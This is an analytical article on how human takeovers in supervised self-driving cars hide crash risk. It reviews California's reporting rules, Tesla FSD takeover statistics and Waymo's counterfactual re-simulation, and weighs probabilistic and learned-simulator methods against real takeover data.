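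The company would have had to report this takeover under the old rule, because it was necessary for safety, but probably doesn't have to under the new one. A single misjudgement is not a malfunction, and the system could drive well before and after it, so the error didn't prevent the system from doing its job "on a sustained basis". The DMV also says it aligned the measure with SAE's vocabulary, in which a system failure means a malfunction, not a lapse caused by the design's limits.

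A broader reading is also defensible. The reporting form's list of causes includes software issues and the actions of other road users, and a company could fairly describe a system that misjudges motorcycles as "degraded". The DMV also says it wants to capture safety-critical events. But the wording favors the narrow reading, so a company could justify using it.

The other reports wouldn't include this takeover either. The driver did the braking, so it doesn't count as hard braking in autonomous mode. The immobilisation rule covers only driverless cars, and there was no crash to report. The DMV can ask a company for details of an incident on a public road, but only if it knows the incident happened.

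Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, and 4.2 million of them were driverless. In the other nearly 5 million miles, a test driver could prevent a crash of this kind without the state learning of it. The DMV should learn more about breakdowns and blocked roads from the new measures, but it will learn little about how often the cars would crash without their test drivers.

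### AMCI's test of Full Self-Driving

California's reports covered cars that companies were testing under a permit, not cars driven by Tesla's customers. Tesla doesn't publish its customers' takeover rates either, so outsiders have tried to count the takeovers themselves.

AMCI Testing, an independent car-testing firm, drove a 2024 Model 3 for more than 1,000 miles on FSD versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3. The route covered city streets, interstate highways, mountain roads and rural two-lane highways in Southern California, according to Government Technology's *How often does Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' require human intervention?*. AMCI's drivers had to intervene more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles.

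Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions*, published in September 2024, compares the 13-mile result with figures Tesla owners had collected for version 12.5.1. Over more than 14,000 miles, the owners recorded one takeover every 31 miles and one critical takeover every 174 miles.

AMCI described its interventions as necessary for safe operation. If all of them count as critical, its rate is 13 times the owners' rate for critical takeovers. Some of the difference comes from how takeovers were classified. AMCI's complaints included lane changes that FSD began only a tenth of a mile before a motorway exit, which many owners would log as a navigation problem. The roads were also different. AMCI's director, Guy Mangiamele, said its professional drivers had "a test mindset", and they may act sooner than owners who know how the car behaves.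 The AMCI figure is best read as falling between the rates for all takeovers and for critical ones.

Mangiamele also reported that FSD sometimes handled a situation correctly many times, often at the same junction, and then failed at it for no obvious reason. One successful pass through a junction is therefore weak evidence that the system can handle it.

### The FSD Community Tracker

The owners' figures come from a website run by Elias Martinez, where Tesla drivers submit records of their trips. Drivers log problems on the car's screen as they happen, and the site gives weekly recognition to the biggest contributors, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2025 Musk shared a chart in which highway miles per critical takeover rose from 85 to 724, and called it "exponential improvement". Hetzner notes that some of the older figures came from before Tesla replaced its highway software, so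 the chart made the improvement look steeper than it was.

The FSD Community Tracker defines a disengagement as the driver steering, braking or pressing the accelerator to correct the car. A disengagement is critical if it concerned safety, which includes avoiding an accident, running a red light or stop sign, driving on the wrong side of the road, or another "unsafe action". Disengagements for wrong lanes, awkward merges or courtesy to other drivers are non-critical. The site records light taps on the accelerator separately as "interventions", a word AMCI used for takeovers.

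Applying these definitions takes judgement. In April 2026 a tester at Teslarati, a Tesla news site, labelled a takeover critical because the route FSD had chosen was illegal and would have led to a ticket. Some readers objected, and the tester conceded that takeovers are hard to label correctly.

Press reports can also mix up the categories. Hetzner gives 40 city miles per critical takeover for version 13.2, while Fortune gives about 340 miles, city and highway together, for version 13.2.9 a few months later. About 62% of the miles on the tracker are city miles, so 40 miles per critical takeover in the city and 724 on highways would average about 60 overall. The 40-mile figure more likely covers all takeovers, not just critical ones, although Tesla may have improved the software between the two reports.

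| FSD version | Miles per critical takeover | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5.1, September 2024 | 174 | Electrek |
| 13.2.9, July 2025 | about 340 | Fortune |
| 14, first weeks, October 2025 | 732 | Electrek |
| 14.1, at its peak | about 9,300 (city only) | Roth |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 | Roth |
| 14, all builds, June 2026 | 1,950 | Roth |

The October 2025 figure of 732 miles per critical takeover comes from Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding*. Owners had then driven a little over 4,000 miles on version 14, which implies about six such takeovers. With so few, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 340 to 2,000 miles, so it was too early to call version 14 disappointing.

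### Why the version 14 figures rose and fell

In a 2026 analysis on a personal blog, Roth extracted the tracker's underlying data and looked at why the figure for version 14.1 reached about 9,300 city miles and then fell to between 1,500 and 2,000. Critics had taken the fall as proof that the software had gotten worse.

Roth tested three explanations. One was that version 14.2 had reached more inexperienced drivers, who might take over more often. Tesla had first given version 14.1 to a small early-access group, then offered version 14.2 to owners of its newer North American cars with a free 30-day trial. Roth removed everyone who had driven less than 50 miles and recalculated the share of drives without a critical takeover. The share changed by no more than half a percentage point for any version, so Roth rejected the explanation.

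Roth found 17 testers with usable records on both versions 13 and 14, and their share of drives without a critical takeover rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points from version 13 to 14. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the software had got worse. Build 14.3.2 did bring back sudden needless braking and navigation errors, but these showed up in the count of all takeovers, not the count of critical ones.

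Roth settled on the third explanation, that the peak came from sparse data. A few early-access drives had gone unusually well, and a single critical takeover soon after a version's release can halve its figure. As more miles were recorded, the figure fell towards its true value.

Sparse data is probably the main cause, but Roth's evidence against the other two possible causes is weaker than it looks. The share of drives without a critical takeover is so close to 100% that a tiny change in it greatly changes the miles between critical takeovers. If an average drive is ten miles long, a share of 99.9% means one critical takeover every 10,000 miles, and a share of 99.4% means one every 1,700. Half a percentage point, which Roth treats as negligible, is enough to account for the entire fall. The 17 testers are also an odd sample, as Roth acknowledges, because it includes only people who had at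 least one critical takeover on both versions, which excludes anyone who had none on version 14.

The June 2026 figure of 1,950 miles is based on more driving and is about five times the 395 miles that Roth gives for version 13.2.9, which is good evidence that the software improved a great deal. But the data come from several hundred keen owners who volunteered them, and 76% of the records for version 14 contain no critical takeover, so a small minority of drivers determines the result.

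### From critical takeovers to crashes

Nobody knows what share of the critical takeovers prevented a crash, so we can't tell from the tracker's figures how often FSD would crash without supervision. Roth divides Tesla's 5.3 million miles per major collision by the tracker's 1,950 miles per critical takeover and gets about 2,700 critical takeovers for each major collision. But Tesla's figure covers collisions that happened with a driver supervising, so the ratio leaves out the ones that drivers prevented.

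FSD alone would match a human driver if about one in every 1,900 critical takeovers prevented a major collision. Tesla's figures for July 2026 work out at 0.18 major collisions per million miles with FSD supervised, and 0.45 for Teslas driven by hand with active safety features. Supervising drivers would have to be preventing the difference, 0.27 major collisions per million miles, for the system alone to match manual driving. One critical takeover every 1,950 miles is 513 per million miles, or about 1,900 for each prevented collision.

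If every critical takeover had prevented a major collision, FSD alone would crash more than 1,000 times as often as a person driving the same kind of car. If only one in 10,000 had prevented one, FSD would crash about half as often as a person. Both estimates rest on the assumptions that the tracker's volunteers resemble Tesla's other customers and that none of the takeovers they labelled non-critical prevented a collision, and neither assumption is certain.

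To estimate the share of critical takeovers that prevented a crash, someone has to work out, for each recorded takeover, what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

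## Working out what would have happened without the takeover

The usual method is re-simulation. Engineers load a recorded takeover into a simulator, leave the driving system in control, and see whether the car hits anything in the next few seconds. The driver who braked behind the van couldn't tell whether the system was about to brake, but the company that made the system can find out by running its software on the recorded sensor data.

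The most detailed public account is *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), which re-simulated the takeovers from 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. It counted every time the automation switched off, however harmless it looked, so no case was left out because of how an operator had labelled it.

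### Waymo's procedure, from takeover to severity grade

Engineers start the simulation at the instant of the takeover, giving the simulator the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, along with the recorded sensor data. The self-driving software then uses this information to drive a simulated car, which usually follows a different path from the one the operator took.

Schwall and colleagues used the software that was in the car at the time of each takeover. Waymo had newer software by 2020 and could have tested it on the same takeovers, but its engineers had used those takeovers to improve it, so it would probably have done better on them than on new situations. The drawback is that the results show how Waymo's cars drove in 2019 and are of little use for judging later software.

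Next, the engineers compare the simulated car's path with the paths that other road users took after the real takeover. If the car is never in the same place as anyone else at the same time, the engineers record no contact. An overlap shows only a possible crash, because the other road users were reacting to the operator and might have reacted differently to the software.

Where paths overlap, a model of human collision avoidance replaces the other person's recorded movements. A modelled driver initially expects, for example, that the car ahead will keep going. If it doesn't, the driver brakes or swerves after a delay, within the limits of what people and vehicles can do. Waymo calibrated these models on recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. It has separate models for lorry drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different surprises, such as a car braking ahead or someone emerging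 from behind an obstruction. Each model gives a single response to a given situation.

The engineers then compare the paths again. If the simulated car still makes contact with anything, they count the takeover as a simulated contact and estimate the severity of the impact from the other object, the speed and the angle. The severity grades come from ISO 26262, an industry standard for vehicle safety, and run from S0, with no injury expected, to S3, with possible critical injuries. S1 begins at a 10% chance of at least a minor injury. Schwall and colleagues split S1 by whether an airbag would go off in any vehicle involved. They assumed a front airbag would go off if the impact changed a vehicle's speed by 10 mph or more.

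### The car that slows for a pedestrian

Schwall and colleagues use a hypothetical case to explain why they need the human models. A Waymo car with another vehicle behind it starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement near a crosswalk. The operator decides that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed. In the re-simulation, the software keeps slowing. The vehicle behind still follows its recorded path, so it drives into the back of the simulated car.

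That crash is an artefact. In reality, the driver behind had no reason to brake, because the Waymo car sped up again. If the software had stayed in control, that driver would have seen the car slowing and probably slowed too.

An invented example shows how much depends on the word "probably". Both vehicles are travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), 15 metres apart, and the software would have braked to a stop at 3 metres per second squared. The driver behind would have braked at 5 metres per second squared after noticing.

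| Driver behind | Result |
|---|---|
| Follows the recorded path and never brakes | Hits the Waymo car with a speed difference of 21 mph |
| Starts braking after 2.5 seconds | Hits it with a speed difference of 13 mph |
| Starts braking after 1.5 seconds | Stays more than 6 metres clear |

The dividing line is a response time of two seconds. If the vehicles weigh the same, the impact changes each one's speed by about half the difference between their speeds, so the 21 mph impact would just reach Waymo's airbag threshold and the 13 mph impact would not. The same takeover could count as an airbag-level crash, a minor contact or nothing, depending on the response time assumed for a driver who only drives at a steady speed in the recording.

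### Google's and Waymo's counts, 2014 to 2019

Google was already using re-simulation when it filed its first disengagement report with California, before its project became Waymo. From September 2014 to November 2015, its cars drove 424,331 miles in the state, and its drivers took over 69 times for safety reasons. Re-simulation ended in contact in 13 of those cases, a rate of about one contact every 32,600 miles. Google's car would have caused ten of the 13 contacts.

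The nine contacts that Harris reported were for the next year, over about 50% more miles. Waymo (2016) told the state that its drivers took over whenever they had any doubt about safety, which helps explain why so few of their takeovers would have ended in contact.

| Period and place | Miles | Takeovers with simulated contact | Miles per simulated contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 to November 2015, California | 424,331 | 13 | 32,600 |
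| December 2015 to November 2016, California | 635,868 | 9 | 71,000 |
| 2019, Phoenix area | 6.1 million | 27 | 226,000 |

The distance between simulated contacts grew about sevenfold in four years. The cars surely improved, but the rows also differ in other ways. With counts as low as 13 and 9, some of the change between the first two years may be chance. The Phoenix cars were a different model and drove in a different place, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph and not in heavy rain or dust storms. The 2019 count is also broader, since it includes someone walking into the side of a stationary car.

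Besides the 69 takeovers in its first California report, Google reported 272 occasions when the car detected a fault in its own technology, such as a broken wire between the main and backup systems, and told the driver to take over at once. Replaying these drives with working software doesn't show what the faulty car would have done without a driver.

### What the crash record alone would have missed

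Fortune (2016) reported that Google's cars had been in 17 accidents in 1.3 million autonomous miles, none of them Google's fault, and remarked that this record made it easy to believe Google was close to deploying whole fleets. Re-simulation without the drivers' takeovers attributed ten contacts to Google's car in about a third of that distance. From the crash record alone, a reader would have concluded that the software never caused a collision.

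In 2019, Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts, and re-simulation without the takeover produced contact in another 27 cases, for 47 events in all. In two of the real contacts, the operator took over too late to avoid the impact, but re-simulation showed that it would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues graded those two by their simulated outcomes, so they report 18 actual events and 29 simulated ones. None of the 47 reached S2 or S3.

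| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions and driveways | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Going by the actual contacts alone, the main hazard for a Waymo car was being hit from behind, which operators could do little to prevent. They could do much more to avoid a vehicle pulling out of a side road, so those collisions are nearly absent from the crash record. Yet they were more dangerous than rear-end collisions. Of the eight events severe enough to set off an airbag, five were simulated, and four of those five were angled collisions.

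One of the three actual airbag-level crashes happened during the 65,000 miles that Waymo's cars drove in 2019 and 2020 with nobody at the wheel. That leaves two in the 6.1 million supervised miles, or about one every 3 million miles. Adding the five simulated crashes raises the rate to one every 870,000 miles. The actual crashes alone would have understated the unsupervised rate at this severity by a factor of three and a half.

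In the worst of the 47, a simulated collision, an oncoming vehicle turned left across the Waymo car's path at traffic lights. The software braked fully but slowed the car by only 12 mph before the impact. In another, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign, and the simulated car slowed from 44 mph to 31 mph before hitting it.

Schwall and colleagues stress that other people's mistakes contributed to nearly all the events, including all eight of the most severe. This matters for assigning blame, but it doesn't reduce the estimate, because a car without a supervisor would encounter the same mistakes. The 27 prevented contacts were avoidable, because a person at the wheel avoided each of them. However, Waymo's operators were selected and trained for the job and had nothing else to do.

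*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to tell whether better driving would have prevented a crash that did happen. The researchers start with a simulated collision and rewind it by about one human reaction time. They then either adjust the driving software's settings or substitute a program trained to avoid collisions, and run the scene again with every other vehicle free to react. If the car no longer crashes, the collision was avoidable, and the software has a defect that its engineers can fix.

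### How a few wrong judgements change the total

More than 99.9% of the takeovers in Phoenix led to no simulated contact. The other 27 were therefore less than 0.1% of the total, so there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles on average.

If the simulation wrongly cleared one takeover in every thousand, it would miss at least 27 contacts, as many as it found. Adding 27 missed contacts would double the number of prevented contacts. With the 19 real contacts from supervised driving included, the estimated unsupervised rate would rise from 7.5 to 12 contacts per million miles. A method that is right about 99.9% of takeovers would therefore still greatly underestimate the unsupervised rate. The count of airbag-level crashes is even more sensitive to such errors. The simulation found only five, so wrongly clearing one takeover in 5,400 would double that count.

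Errors in the other direction, where a simulated contact would not have happened, have a limited effect. Even if all 27 simulated contacts were false alarms, the estimate would fall only to the 19 real contacts. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened, because people might have behaved differently, and that some takeovers that looked harmless might have ended in a crash if, say, the other driver had been distracted at the critical moment.

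A flat error rate of one in a thousand is too pessimistic for most takeovers. If an operator takes over on an empty road to pull into a depot, no plausible simulation error could produce a crash. The mistakes will cluster in the close calls. If 1,000 of the 27,000 takeovers were close calls, simulation errors in 2.7% of them would double the count. That rate is easy to believe when the outcome can depend on half a second of reaction time. Waymo examines near misses as well as contacts, but the 2020 paper doesn't give the number of takeovers or close calls, so outsiders can't make this calculation with real figures.

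### What the procedure leaves out

The single fixed response is the most important simplification, and it can make the count too high or too low. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) gives an extreme example. The study simulated one vehicle following another, copied the simulation at a chosen moment and made the leading vehicle brake in the copy. In a pilot run, the following vehicle used a standard car-following model at its default settings and never hit the leading vehicle, because that model keeps very large gaps. Contacts can occur only if the simulated drivers follow as closely as some real drivers do, so the main study varied them from timid to aggressive.

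Other simulators produce people who react too little. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares the crash generator CrashSim with two earlier ones, LD-scene and Strive, in which road users made little attempt to respond to the emergency just before impact. An analyst who used people like that in a re-simulation would count crashes that real drivers would have avoided.

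Sometimes Waymo has to decide case by case how another driver would have behaved. In the head-on event, a vehicle came the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. In simulation the Waymo car stopped, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. This outcome assumes the other driver would have carried on without reacting. Schwall and colleagues justify that assumption by the person's driving up to that point, which they judged to be that of someone seriously impaired or exhausted. That seems reasonable, but if the simulation had used a model of an ordinary driver, the other vehicle might have swerved, leaving four simulated airbag-level crashes instead of five.

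The overlap check can also miss crashes, because the re-simulation uses the human models only where paths overlap. For example, a plank falls off a lorry, the operator takes over and brakes hard, and the driver behind swerves into the next lane. In the re-simulation, the software brakes a second later and harder. By then the recorded vehicle has already left the lane, so the check finds no overlap and counts no crash. Without the takeover, the driver behind would still have been in the lane when the software braked, with less time to react.

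The simulation covers only a few seconds after the takeover. A longer one would be less reliable, because human behaviour becomes harder to predict and the recorded sensor data soon stop matching what the simulated car would see as it moves away from the real car's path. But a short simulation can miss mistakes that take longer to cause harm. If a car stops in a live traffic lane and the operator drives it away, the simulation shows a stationary car and no collision, even though another vehicle might have hit it a minute later.

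Schwall and colleagues also model only the first impact, so the simulation stops before a car would have spun into a second vehicle. The effect is small in their area, where 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles have no second impact worse than the first. For fatal collisions the figure is 95%. Leaving out second impacts doesn't change the number of simulated contacts, but it may make a few look milder than they would have been.

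Finally, only Waymo can run the procedure, because it requires Waymo's software, recordings and models of human behaviour. The company described all 47 contacts and published diagrams of the most severe, so outsiders can dispute those individually. They can't do the same for the more than 27,000 takeovers that Waymo judged would have ended without contact, where, by the calculation above, mistakes would distort the estimate most. An independent auditor could check a random sample of these, and finding no missed contact among 3,000 would be good evidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand. Checking the close calls first would take fewer cases.

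### Giving each takeover a probability

A better method is to stop sorting takeovers into contacts and non-contacts. For each takeover, the analyst estimates the chance that a crash would have followed, and then adds up the chances:

expected prevented crashes = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance for the first takeover, p₂ for the second, and so on through all n takeovers. Dividing the sum by the miles driven gives the counterfactual intervention rate. In 2020, Schwall and colleagues chose single outcomes for transparency and simplicity, but mentioned probabilistic outcomes as a possible improvement.

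To estimate the chance that a takeover prevented a crash, the analyst runs the simulation many times, drawing the other person's response time, braking strength and attention from realistic ranges, and records how often it ends in a crash. In the pedestrian example, the driver behind hits the Waymo car if they take longer than two seconds to respond. If one driver in ten would be that slow, the takeover counts as 0.1 of a prevented contact, whereas simulating only a typical response would give zero.

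The next table applies this to an invented fleet with 27,000 takeovers.

| Number of takeovers | Chance of a contact in each | Expected contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.6 |
| 900 | 1 in 100 | 9 |
| 70 | 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 30 | 4 in 5 | 24 |
| 27,000 | | 49.6 |

A simulation that used only the most likely response would count 30 contacts, all in the last group. The probability-weighted total is about 50, and the difference comes from the many takeovers that would probably have been fine. The total is still sensitive to small errors, since raising the first group's chance to 1 in 1,000 would add 23 contacts. But the method shows which group of takeovers the total depends on, so an analyst knows where better data would help.

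The same simulation runs can also show how severe a crash would have been. If 10% of them end in contact and 1% in an impact strong enough to deploy an airbag, the takeover adds 0.1 to the count of prevented crashes and 0.01 to the count of prevented airbag crashes. An analyst combining prevented crashes with airbag crashes that actually happened would use the 0.01.

Waymo could do part of this years ago. According to its *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017), its engineers could create hundreds and sometimes thousands of variations on each takeover by changing the positions and speeds of other road users. They used the variations to find the cause of a mistake and test the fix, and for that it doesn't matter how common each variation is. To estimate the probability of a crash, though, the analyst has to weight each variation by how often it would occur. Otherwise, a thousand far-fetched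 variations that end in a crash would outweigh the ordinary ones that don't.

Inattention is the hardest factor to weight. As Astarita and Giofré (2019) point out in *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation*, traffic simulators generally contain drivers who avoid crashes by design. They instead make a simulated driver stop reacting for a set time while holding the same speed, then see what the vehicle hits and with how much energy. This also produces crashes that ordinary simulations can't, such as when a driver runs a red light or drifts into a barrier. To use this method on takeovers, an analyst would also need to know how often real drivers lapse for one, two or five seconds.

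What the recording shows should change these odds. Compared with the average driver, the wrong-way driver in Phoenix was much more likely to be unable to react, and a person who had already begun to brake before the takeover was much less likely.

The driving software also behaves differently from one run to the next, as AMCI's testers found with FSD. A single re-simulation might miss a failure, so the analyst should repeat the simulation with small changes in timing and sensor noise and count the failures when estimating the probability of a crash.

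### Simulators that learn from recorded driving

Since 2025, much of the new work on driving simulation has involved world models. These are generative AI models that produce a plausible continuation of a scene, usually as video, in response to the car's actions. They could fix two of the problems above, because they can generate new sensor data when the simulated car leaves the recorded path, and the other road users in them can react to the car.

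In February 2026 Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Genie 3. It generates both camera images and lidar data (distances measured by laser). A simulation can follow a real event at first and then switch to generated data. Waymo contrasts this with older methods that rebuild a scene from recordings, whose images break down when the simulated route differs too much from the real one. Waymo says the model can test whether its car could safely have driven more confidently in a situation where it yielded, which is the same kind of exercise as re-simulating a takeover. The announcement gives no figures on how often simulated outcomes match reality.

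Tesla also has a neural-network simulator. TeslaMagz, a site that covers the company, reports that engineers can use it to replay moments when FSD made a mistake and see how a retrained version would drive. This is a sensible way to test a fix, but it doesn't estimate the rate of prevented crashes, because the retrained version might avoid a crash that the owner's version would have caused. Schwall and colleagues used the old software for the same reason. To estimate that rate, Tesla would have to replay each takeover with the version of FSD that the owner was using.

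Reactive simulators reduce one known error. If the other vehicles only repeat their recorded paths, they can drive into a simulated car that is no longer where it was in the recording, as in the pedestrian example. Researchers call these "ghost" collisions. Driving software had significantly fewer of them in the learned simulator from *CausalDrive* (2026) than in a replay of recorded paths. But fewer collisions alone don't show that a simulator is accurate, because one that never produced a collision would score best on that measure.

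Some learned simulators rarely produce a crash, even when a real one was about to happen. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests two of them, Vista and GEM, on dashcam video from 100 real crashes. The researchers gave each model the scene shortly before the impact and the path the camera car took, and the model generated everything else. Even when started half a second before the collision, Vista produced a crash in only 9% of cases and GEM in 12%.

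The models avoided the crash in several ways. Most often the camera car left its prescribed path, for example by slowing or stopping. In other cases the gap between the vehicles stopped closing. When a van crossed in front of the camera car in Vista's simulation, the van vanished. If a simulator brakes for the car, the re-simulation won't show the mistake it is meant to reveal.

The researchers trace this to the training data, which consist almost entirely of drives that ended safely. This is partly because the drivers and safety operators who collected the data resolved most conflicts before they became crashes. The supervising driver therefore distorts the evidence by keeping crashes out of both the record and the data used to train a simulator to predict what happens next.

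The proposed remedy was a new model trained on a roughly even mix of ordinary driving and real accident videos. Starting from half a second before impact, it generated the crash in 86% of cases. It also produced more false alarms, generating a collision in 8% of 50 clips of uneventful driving from the same accident collection, against 2% for Vista and GEM. On clips from a standard set of routine driving, none of the three models exceeded 1%.

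An 8% false alarm rate is too high for counting prevented crashes. Suppose 50 of 27,000 takeovers prevented a crash. A model as accurate as the corrected one would find 43 of the 50, but it would also report about 2,200 crashes that would not have happened. Even with a 1% false alarm rate, it would report about 270. Vista would find four or five and raise about 540 false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair, because these models started from one image, while a company re-simulating a takeover has the full recording. The corrected model might still help by screening out nine in ten takeovers so that engineers could study the rest closely.

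The Wisconsin researchers also tried the model on a situation that resembles a takeover. A safety operator drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy that rolled into its path, and braked. For ten moments in each of six trials, the models generated videos of what would follow if the van braked and if it drove on, and a scoring formula chose the better option. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the formula chose braking every time with the corrected model's videos, but only 30% of the time with Vista's. In three cases before the crossing, the corrected model's videos led it to choose braking too early. Since the operator always stopped, the test doesn't show whether the generated collisions match what would have happened. Researchers could check this by letting the van hit the dummy.

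### Checks against real outcomes

For ordinary driving, researchers have compared simulated results directly with real ones. *Sim2Val* (2025) took recordings of an automated car at junctions, on curves and at stops, replayed the first two seconds of each, and then let the software drive for eight seconds in simulation. The results correlated highly with the real drives on measures such as how well the car kept to the centre of its lane and how close it was to the nearest road user at the end. These checks are useful, but they cover things that happen on every drive, and a simulator can get those right while getting collisions wrong.

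The models of human reactions have been tested more closely. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents a new one, built at Waymo and Delft University of Technology. The model closely reproduces when people respond to a hazard, which manoeuvre they choose and how they carry it out in two recent driving simulator studies. It also matches average results from earlier research.

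Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD, for Reference Driver, and judges its own car against it as a benchmark of a careful, competent human driver. The model is a good standard for a car to meet, but it doesn't represent other road users well. If the driver behind in a re-simulation were always careful and competent, the analyst would miss the contacts that depend on someone looking away.

The most direct test would use crashes that happened while the software was still driving. An engineer could re-simulate each one from a few seconds before impact, with the same software version, and see how often the simulated car crashes too. The Wisconsin study tested its video models this way on crashes between ordinary vehicles. Waymo had only 19 real contacts in its supervised miles in 2019, and in some of them the operator had already taken over, so one year would have provided a small test. Re-simulating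 close calls in which nobody took over and nothing happened would also show how many false crashes the simulator produces.

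## Allowing for the driver: needless takeovers and missed errors

Re-simulation starts from the takeovers in the log, most of which the driver chose to make. A nervous driver takes over more often than a calm one using the same software, and a driver looking at a phone may not take over at all. Before treating the log as a record of the system's mistakes, an analyst has to work out which takeovers were needless and which errors the driver missed.

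### How drivers distort the record

| What the driver does | Raw takeover count | Estimated unsupervised crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over needlessly | Too high | Little effect, if re-simulation clears the takeover |
| Misses an error | Too low | Right on average if the analyst adds realised crashes, too low otherwise |
| Causes a crash by taking over | Slightly too high | Too high |
| Takes over early | Too high | Usually too low, because the simulation may end before the danger arrives |
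| Uses the system on easier roads | Too low | Too low for the whole operational design domain |
| Switches the system off before places where it fails | Harmless takeovers replace needed ones | Too low |

Needless takeovers are the easiest of these to correct, because re-simulation shows that nothing would have happened without them. Some takeovers don't come from the driver. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describes systems that switch themselves off when their cameras or sensors detect an inattentive driver. These shutoffs aren't evidence of how well the car was driving, and they remove some of the miles in which an error would have been most likely to go unnoticed.

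A missed error produces no takeover. If it leads to a crash, that crash is included in the count of actual crashes, so the total is still right. Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert point to fatal collisions involving Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise in which neither the driver nor the system responded adequately to a visible obstacle. Those errors would not appear in a count of takeovers alone. If a missed error harms nobody, perhaps because the junction was empty, it appears in neither count. This doesn't bias the estimate on average, since a car without a supervisor would have been equally lucky, but it leaves the analyst with less evidence.

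A car's design also affects how many errors drivers correct. According to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2024), drivers used to systems that switch off when they steer are less willing to steer or hold the wheel in difficult situations. Two cars with equally good software could therefore have different takeover counts.

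A takeover that causes a crash makes the system look worse than it is (this is the q in the earlier formula). Re-simulation can identify many of these crashes, and the analyst should leave out any that the software would have avoided on its own.

Early takeovers are harder to deal with. Suppose a car is doing 50 mph towards a lane closure, and the driver takes over 15 seconds before the cones. The system may have been about to merge, or it may not have noticed the closure. A raw count includes the takeover in both cases. A five-second re-simulation ends long before the cones and shows no contact, so it classes the takeover as needless in both cases. Simulating the full 15 seconds would include the closure, but the result would be much less reliable.

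Drivers also choose where to use the system. Tesla acknowledges that conditions its studies don't control for could influence when owners switch FSD on. In its 2025 North American data, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, against 46% of miles driven by hand in Teslas with active safety features. FSD's recorded rate was 0.20 major collisions per million miles. If FSD had kept the same rate on each type of road but been used on the manual drivers' mix of roads, its overall rate would have been 0.26, or 31% higher. This correction doesn't cover choices within a type of road, such as using FSD on a quiet residential street and driving by hand past a school at closing time.

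Supervising drivers hide more of a system's errors as they learn where it fails. A commuter whose car misjudges one blind junction about once in every 50 passes might, after a fright, switch the system off 200 metres before the junction every morning. The log would then show a harmless takeover, and re-simulation would find no error because the simulated seconds end before the car reaches the junction. A driverless taxi sent along that road 250 times a year would make the mistake about five times. To find such errors, a company has to send its cars along routes that the supervising driver didn't choose and can't avoid.

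### What happened around 16,446 real takeovers

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The researchers recorded some of the drives around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers contributed the rest. All the drives were recorded with equipment based on openpilot, open-source software that can either drive the car or just log what the factory system does. The factory system was in use in about two-thirds of the takeovers. For each takeover, the dataset has road video and vehicle data from ten seconds before the system switched off to ten seconds after.

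| What the car was doing | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping its lane or following another vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes or merging | 2,581 | 16% |
| Something unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

About 60% of the takeovers therefore coincided with a turn, lane change or stop that the driver had probably planned. Many driver-assist systems can't turn at junctions or stop for lights, so their drivers have to take over there even when nothing has gone wrong. FSD can do both, so its takeovers would fall into these categories in different proportions. The categories are also approximate. When members of the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, 79% of the new labels matched.

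Wang and Zhou then looked at why drivers took over while following another vehicle. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did just after taking over, and used it to predict how a person would have driven in the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted for a gap of that size. So a system that brakes late but safely will produce more takeovers than one that brakes as a person would, even if neither would have crashed.

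The researchers also reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, screened from 5,781 takeovers at more than walking pace. In 43% of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 11% another vehicle had cut in. In 97 cases, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them. Those are good candidates for system errors, though the recordings don't show which component was at fault. Several of the screening criteria, such as hard braking and fast steering, describe the driver's reaction, so the 749 cases may include needless takeovers in which a startled driver braked hard.

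Many drivers took over while the danger was still growing. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (how long until impact if neither vehicle changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. With margins like these, drivers who responded a second later could fail to prevent some crashes.

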